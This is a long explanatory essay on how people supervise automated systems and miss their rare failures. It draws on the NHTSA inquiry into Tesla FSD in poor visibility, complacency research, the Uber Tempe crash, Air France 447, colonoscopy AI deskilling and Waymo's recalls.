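In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA reported its findings so far in two documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one closing the initial investigation and the other opening the engineering analysis.

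The inquiry concerns the part of FSD meant to tell drivers when conditions exceed what the car can handle. Tesla added this "degradation detection system" by software update when it moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired, by glare or dust for example, and alert the driver in time to respond. A disagreement between cameras and radar can reveal that one of them is impaired, but with cameras alone, the software has to detect poor images without a second kind of sensor to compare them with.

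In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar environments, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The impaired cameras did not give the system a clear enough view of the road to drive, and the system did not detect the problem in time to warn the driver.

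Tesla began work on a better detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the new version might have changed the outcome of three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it, so an owner had little chance of knowing what their car could detect.

A detector that misses problems can do more harm than having no detector, because drivers may take the absence of an alert as evidence that the cameras are working well. Suppose glare or dust badly impairs the cameras for one minute in every 100. A driver without a detector should assume a 1 in 100 chance of trouble in any minute and judge the conditions with her own eyes. A driver who believes that the detector catches 99% of the impaired minutes will put the chance at about 1 in 10,000 whenever there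 is no alert. If the detector catches only half of them, the true chance is about 1 in 200, or 50 times what she thinks.

A driver might see the glare, but she can't see what the cameras detect, and if the car drives on without an alert, she may conclude that they are working well enough. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow an automated aid, or treat the lack of an alert as guidance, instead of using other available evidence. NHTSA has not shown that any of the nine drivers reasoned this way. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, says only that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

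In the letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since a detector that reacts to every low sun will produce many false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore those. NHTSA asked for Tesla's counts of correct, false and missed detections, which would show how the company balanced the two kinds of error. The agency also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise and how well customers understand its limits.

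Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026. The inquiry was still open after a crash on October 13, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It seems to have still been open in early December, with no recall. In the crash, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

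Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a small number, but nobody can yet calculate a failure rate from it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage for each driving mode and model, but not for each kind of visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust.

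In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD over traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that the inquiry began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Red lights are common, and Tesla says FSD can respond to them. A driver who has watched her car stop at hundreds of red lights has little reason to expect it to miss one.

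### Tesla's statements and its safety figures

Tesla formally requires drivers to supervise at all times. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports the company's statement that Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. It also describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas.

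Elsewhere, Tesla and Musk have given drivers a different impression. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote on its website that FSD "Drives for You" and put the requirement for active supervision in a footnote in smaller print. Tesla also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked whether he could text while using it, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA has not ruled on the statements, but several of them describe the conditions that the inquiry is about.

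The formal warning to pay attention at all times is accurate, but it does little to help drivers judge when the car is likely to fail. It applies equally on a clear morning, when the car will almost certainly be fine, and in a dust cloud, when it may not be. After a few hundred uneventful trips, drivers may come to see the warning as a legal formality. To know when supervision matters most, they need to know which conditions the car handles badly, and a claim that it works in all conditions implies that there are none.

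Tesla responds to its critics mainly by citing its safety record. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* gives the company's figures for a 12-month period, published in October 2026.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Compared with the average US driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,164 | 1 |
| Tesla, driven manually with safety features on | 2,031,221 | 3.1 |
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 | 9.1 |

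Tesla advertises that its cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) go nine times as far between major collisions as the average driver. But Teslas driven by a person already go about three times as far as the average driver, so a large part of the advantage comes from the cars, their safety features, their owners or the places they drive. It is fairer to compare Teslas with and without FSD, and those using it go about three times as far.

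A threefold lead could still come from the mix of driving conditions. Two equally safe ways of driving might each have one major collision per 10 million miles in easy conditions and one per million in hard conditions. If people use the first for trips that are 95% easy miles and the second for trips that are 60% easy miles, the first will average 6.9 million miles per collision and the second 2.2 million, slightly more than a threefold difference. The real mix for Teslas may be nothing like this, but the published averages can't rule it out.

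The figures also describe FSD with a driver supervising it. When the driver brakes for something FSD missed, those miles still count in FSD's favour. The figures don't show how safe the car would be if drivers stopped watching, though a reader might assume they do from a claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human.

The rules for counting crashes also affect how safe a system appears. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that nobody has independently audited the numbers and that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. US reporting rules for driver assistance use 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash to escape a situation that FSD got into, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. NHTSA found that Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures typically counted only crashes that set off airbags or similar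 devices. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021, and Tesla could miss even a severe crash if the car had no signal or the impact broke its antenna.

With a driver watching, FSD may well be safer on average than ordinary driving. At 6 million miles per major collision, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 500 years. But because dust clouds are rare, FSD could perform very poorly in them and still have an average that good.

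In one of the statements on NHTSA's list, Tesla openly reasons from average to rare conditions. It wrote that every three and a half minutes its fleet covers half a million miles, as much as a person might drive in 50 years, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A large fleet will certainly meet more strange scenarios than any one driver, but engineers still have to find those moments in the data, label them correctly, train the software on them and check that the training worked before it can handle them. Tesla has told NHTSA that it had trouble identifying even the crashes.

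## What happens when a person has to notice a rare failure and take over?

When partial automation meets something outside its coverage, the outcome depends on a driver who may not have needed to step in for months. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. All of that has to fit into the time before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

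A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet every second, so a driver often has only a few seconds to notice a failure and take over. The crew of an airliner at cruising altitude may have minutes. In both cases, long use of a reliable system tends to make noticing the failure and taking over slower or less certain.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they can and leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate. He then has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. She gives several reasons why he will struggle:

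1. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only watching, an expert may control the plant like a beginner.
2. Knowledge fades too. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this.
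3. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has very little to go on.
4. People can't keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge puts the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
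5. The operator can't check the automation's decisions as it makes them. The computer is there because it decides faster and takes more into account than he can, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable.
6. Takeovers come at bad moments. Something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer other demands on him.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

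Her paper is a short argument with no experiment of its own. She says that skills fade but not how quickly, which matters because a supervisor whose skills last for years is much better prepared to take over than one whose skills last for weeks. Her claim about vigilance is bolder, and later experiments only partly support it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the volunteers had to catch them. For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. For another, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

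After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability caught about four in five. People seem more likely to stop checking a system that performs consistently, even when it doesn't perform especially well.

When watching the gauges was the volunteers' only task, they caught the failures efficiently however reliable the automation was. This counts against the idea that people simply can't monitor automation. But even the more reliable version of the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so the experiment can't show how the volunteers would have done after a year with nothing to find.

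In *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007), Bailey and Scerbo came closer to realistic conditions by using automation that failed much less often. They found that people monitored it less well as its reliability rose. A laboratory still can't reproduce the failure rate of the invented car service from earlier, which fails once in about 90,000 trips. For failures that rare, researchers have to extrapolate from laboratory results or study accidents.

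Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. People become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automation for their attention. Checking a gauge that is nearly always normal seldom reveals anything, so they look instead at tasks where their attention makes a difference.

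Researchers have found that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't remove this complacency. More practice with a reliable system gives people very few failures to learn from.

A person can miss a failure without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers should compare people with an ideal monitor, who would also look away from a reliable gauge most of the time and so miss some failures. On that view, a driver who misses a hazard during a one-second glance at her mirror has been unlucky, and she is complacent only if she looks away more than the failure rate and the stakes justify.

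Automation bias can also make people miss a failure. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded about six times in ten, while students without it responded nearly every time. The researchers called these misses omission errors. They also found commission errors, in which students followed a wrong recommendation even though the instruments contradicted it.

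The students may have been careless because no lives were at stake, but Parasuraman and Manzey report both kinds of error among experts too, and in teams as well as individuals. They also conclude that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a mapped route while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

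| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she is a vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
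| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

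The system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

This was a gap inside the operational design domain (ODD). Uber allowed testing on that road at night, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training covered such crossings.

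Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to step in during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the emergency began, and for most of the approach it had given her no sign that it was failing.

An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. A driver watching the road as the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had nearly two seconds to see the woman and start braking. A driver who saw her when the radar detected her would have had 3.5 seconds to start braking.

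The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile.

The NTSB considered the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be right, but she was streaming a television show for the whole trip, which was a choice rather than a gradual drift of attention. Her 73 previous runs may have made that choice feel safe. We can't tell from one operator's behaviour how much of her distraction came from the automation and how much from the appeal of her phone.

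The NTSB also held Uber responsible for conditions that made operators more likely to miss a failure. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the staff in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided a collision in 17. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figure might have been lower.

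### Understanding the failure and deciding what to do

A person who notices a failure immediately may still not understand it. Automation can make a failure harder to understand by hiding the problem as it grows. Bainbridge describes control systems that keep correcting for a fault, so operators can't see the trend until it is beyond control. She argues that automatic systems should "fail obviously" rather than degrade gradually.

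On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot's disconnection was obvious, but within four and a half minutes the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The table follows the timeline in the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air safety investigation authority.

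| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly twice. |
| 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full power and continues to pull the nose up. |
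| 97 | The captain returns from his rest. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 132 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. The speed readings return and so does the stall warning. |
| 263 | The recordings end. |

The crew of Air France flight 447 noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and 11 seconds later one of them had identified the loss of airspeed readings. But the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that they never connected this loss with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also found that they never diagnosed the stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

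The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and it had been working again for about 15 seconds when the continuous stall warning began. By then, the main danger came from the aircraft's climb and loss of speed after the pilot's own inputs. Bainbridge had described a similar problem in industrial plants, where an operator whose manual skills have faded can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own last action.

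The stall warning made this even harder. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, then started again after the pilot lowered the nose. The pilot could have concluded from this that lowering the nose was a mistake, but the recordings don't show whether he did.

The captain had to work out what was happening from even less information. He had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and when he came back the aircraft was already stalled, so he had not seen the climb that led to the stall. He had to act without the kind of picture of the current state that, according to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants spent up to half an hour building.

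Neither copilot on Air France Flight 447 had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's news summary, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. But BEA's training records show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying did his in February 2009, four months before the accident. Either he couldn't recall it in time or the situation over the Atlantic wasn't similar enough to remind him of it.

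Other A330 and A340 crews had temporarily lost their airspeed readings in cruise without crashing, so it would be too strong to say that automation had made a crash inevitable.

### Announced takeovers and silent failures

Many driving simulator studies have measured takeovers. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. An alert then sounds, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake or steer.

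*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took roughly three seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

Slow responses matter most when time is short, but an average doesn't show them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A designer who allows three seconds therefore can't count on every driver being ready. The slowest times don't measure how quickly people can take over in an emergency, though, because drivers with no reason to hurry may take their time.

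Takeover times measured after an alert are a poor guide to silent failures, which drivers must notice for themselves. Participants also know they are in an experiment about automated driving, and many face several takeovers within an hour. A driver on her thousandth uneventful trip gets no alert when the system fails silently, and she isn't expecting to take over. And a first touch of the brake or wheel doesn't mean that the driver has understood the hazard or chosen the right response.

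About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same trip, the car sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. When the car failed to recognise the woman in the road, its only alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

She had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert, which gives a rough idea of how early a warning would have had to come. If the car had alerted her when its radar first detected the woman, and she had responded at the same speed, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, half a second more than the car needed to stop. An alert as the car came out of the curve would have left 0.9 seconds, too little to stop. An alert when the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for a three-second response.

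The car would therefore have had to warn the operator when its software classed the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path, before it had any sign that she was in danger. A car that sounded an alert for every such object would do so constantly. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds can be handled only by a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

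### Acting with skills that have gone unused

Flying hours are a poor measure of how much a pilot has practised flying by hand, because they include time on autopilot. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. BEA's figures don't separate hand flying from the rest, so they can't show whether his manual skill had declined.

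Colonoscopy offers a more direct comparison. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

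Before their centres had AI, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Once the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

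The result fits the idea that doctors come to rely on the AI and search less well without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could also explain the fall.

One large change came when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent examining each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

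Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate of 28.4% without it. Loss of unaided skill doesn't readily explain why doctors did no better with AI than they had before using it. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may be due to chance.

A change in the patients could explain both lower rates without any loss of skill among the doctors. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this AI system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did the same here, a rate of 25.3% with AI implies about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% they observed. They suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. They can't tell from their data which explanation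 is correct.

Even if AI caused the fall, it may not have "deskilled" the doctors. The researchers discount other changes over time partly because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over so short a period. The same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded those skills in three months. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", and they suggest in the paper that doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI.

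At a takeover, someone whose attention has slipped might recover as soon as she knows the aid is off, while someone who has lost a skill needs practice to regain it. These doctors could tell when the AI was off, because its marks were missing from the screen, yet their detection rate was still lower. A trial would give a clearer answer if it assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then tested both groups unaided.

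### Does more automation make failures worse?

The evidence so far suggests that as automation takes over more of a job, routine performance improves but people cope less well when the automation fails. Researchers call the machine's share of the job the degree of automation. At a low degree, the machine only gathers or analyses information for a person. At a higher degree it recommends an action, and at a still higher degree it carries the action out.

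In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people performed worse when the automation failed and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was greatest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

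This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (2017), Sebok and Wickens built it into computer models of how operators behave, along with the added difficulty of failures operators don't expect. Such models could help designers compare systems before building them, but the accuracy of their predictions depends on whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory.

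Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that complex workplaces show the trade-off expected from laboratory studies, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when it fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, professional crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can catch a mistake.

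Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. A proper test would put crews with different degrees of automation through comparable failures of that automation. Otherwise, finding no difference between the crews reveals little about failures. The objection still has force against anyone who applies the laboratory result directly to a control room. It is weaker for cars, where the supervisor is usually alone, has little special training and may be looking at a phone.

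Even where the trade-off is real, more automation can still be safer overall. The harm depends on how often the system fails and how often the person catches the failure:

uncaught failures = system failures × (1 − share that the person catches)

Suppose a car has 1,000 failures per million hours and its driver catches 90% of them, which leaves 100 uncaught. An improved version has only 100 failures per million hours, but its driver pays less attention and catches 30%, which leaves 70 uncaught, so the improved car is still safer. If the first driver had caught 99% of the failures, only 10 would have gone uncaught, and the improved car would be seven times as dangerous as the original.

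Crash files can't supply the share that drivers catch, since they leave out most of the successful takeovers.

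## Why are rare failures hard to anticipate?

A driver using partial automation may catch a failure that the car's engineers never foresaw, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so its safety depends more on what the engineers knew to prepare for. Waymo says its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company still recalled them at least eight times between February 2024 and November 2026.

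| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a towed vehicle |
| June 2024 | 672 | Responded badly to poles |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Failed to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before stopped school buses had finished |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
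| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic |

The recalls grew with the fleet, from 444 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) to 1,212 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and 4,488 eighteen months later. None of these conditions would surprise an experienced driver, but the company failed to anticipate them despite having so much driving data.

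### Ordinary factors in unusual combinations

Waymo's February 2024 recall followed two collisions with the same pickup truck, a few minutes apart. Waymo said at the time that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across two lanes. Tow trucks, pickups and badly hitched vehicles are all familiar. Engineers could list such things fairly quickly, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list.

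Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, about as many as Waymo's does, and 20 factors affect how well its cars drive, such as rain, glare, a faded lane line or a vehicle being towed. Each factor is unusual on one trip in 100, independently of the others.

| Unusual factors on one trip | Possible combinations | Trips per week with such a combination | How often the fleet meets a particular one |
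|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | about 7,900 | 50 times a week |
| 3 | 1,140 | about 480 | every two weeks |
| 4 | 4,845 | about 20 | every four years |

The fleet meets a combination of four of the 20 factors about 20 times a week. After a year of driving, roughly three-quarters of the combinations it meets will still be new to it. With 100 factors, there would be 3.9 million four-factor combinations.

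Most combinations are harmless, because a car that copes with rain and with a faded lane line will usually cope with both together. Factors also tend to occur together. Roadworks often happen at night, with flashing lights and police nearby, so that combination is much more common than it would be if the factors were independent, and engineers can prepare for it. They have no similar reason to expect a pickup travelling backwards across two lanes.

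### Conditions missing from the training data

Much of a driverless car's software learns from examples. Engineers train a model by adjusting it until its predictions fit a large set of recorded situations as closely as possible on average. Suppose 100 of 100 million recorded situations show police cars closing a lane. A model that gets all 100 wrong loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy, so training barely corrects the mistake.

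Engineers can give examples of a rare condition extra weight in training, but only if they know to look for them. If the data contain none, the model will still make a prediction when it encounters the condition on the road, and it may give no sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

An autonomous vehicle with experience on one kind of road can still meet unfamiliar rare situations on another. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, after years on city streets. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said that construction and police activity, for example, can differ there.

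Five months later, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway roadworks. The company has said that the cars sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, but has not said whether its training data had too few of them.

### The long tail

Engineers can let self-driving cars drive, wait for failures and fix the cause of each one. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this may stop helping long before a car is safe enough because of the long tail, a very large number of separate conditions that are each very rare but together account for a substantial share of failures.

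Compare two cars. One has ten hazards, each of which causes a failure once per million miles. The other has 100,000 hazards, each of which causes a failure once per ten billion miles. Both fail once per 100,000 miles:

10 × 1/1,000,000 = 100,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that engineers permanently fix each hazard the first time it causes a failure. The share of the original failure rate that remains is, on average,

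share remaining = e^(−miles driven × failures per mile from each hazard)

| Miles driven | Remaining with 10 hazards | Remaining with 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | effectively none | 99% |
| 10 billion | effectively none | 37% |

The ten-hazard car needs only ten repairs. Over 100 million miles, engineers make about 1,000 repairs to the long-tail car, all of them successful, but reduce its failure rate by only 1% because the hazards they fixed would hardly ever have come up again.

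Koopman's argument assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. But teaching a car to stay clear of a badly towed pickup might also help it with a badly towed boat. If the 100,000 hazards come in families of 100, and each repair fixes a whole family, the repairs made over 100 million miles would lower the failure rate by about 63% instead of 1%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far repairs generalise, which outsiders can't easily judge.

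His other assumptions make the outlook too optimistic, because engineers don't notice every failure, some repairs don't work, and a repair can create a new hazard.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Engineers can't tell which of the two cars they have from the total number of failures. If they drove each car for 100 million miles without repairing anything, it would fail about 1,000 times. To tell the cars apart, they would have to look at how often each kind of failure occurred.

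The statistician I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. He credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 failures. It would have been new only if none of the other 999 were of the same kind. Repeating this for every failure gives the share that would have been new, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by 1,000.

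After 1,000 failures, the ten-hazard car will have produced each kind about 100 times. No kind appears only once, so the estimated chance that its next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen is zero. The long-tail car will have produced about 990 kinds once and five kinds twice, so its estimated chance is 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent and that the mix of conditions stays the same. Waymo's freeway incidents show how much these assumptions matter. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

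Counting those by car gives 13 observations of two kinds, seen six and seven times, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. But cars that run the same software and meet the same roadworks aren't independent. Counting by day gives three observations, and driving between cones happened on only one day, so the estimate is one in three. Three days are far too few for a reliable figure, but the estimate of zero would have been falsely reassuring.

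Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same kind. If all 13 are labeled "construction zone entries", there is only one kind and the estimate predicts no new ones, while a finer description might make almost every entry unique. The count also excludes silent failures unless somebody finds them later, and the estimate doesn't measure how much harm the unseen failures would do.

Repairs cause another difficulty, because a hazard that engineers fix immediately can't cause a second failure. Even a car with only ten kinds of hazard would then fail exactly once from each. Engineers can avoid this problem by continuing to log each hazardous condition after they have fixed the car's response to it.

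### Parts that work separately and fail together

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this behaviour to an interaction between software that predicted what nearby road users would do next and software that kept the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The second had been in use before without causing this problem.

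Waymo changed its prediction method in its August 20 release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car out of the way.

Testing two parts separately might not reveal a failure that occurs only when they interact. Software with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs of parts, and changing one part affects 49 of those pairs. Engineers therefore can't assume that a part they didn't change will behave as before.

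Media reports prompted NHTSA to investigate Waymo, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo sent out a repair so that its vehicles would no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. It filed a recall on December 10, nearly two months into the investigation, and reported 12 citations but no collisions.

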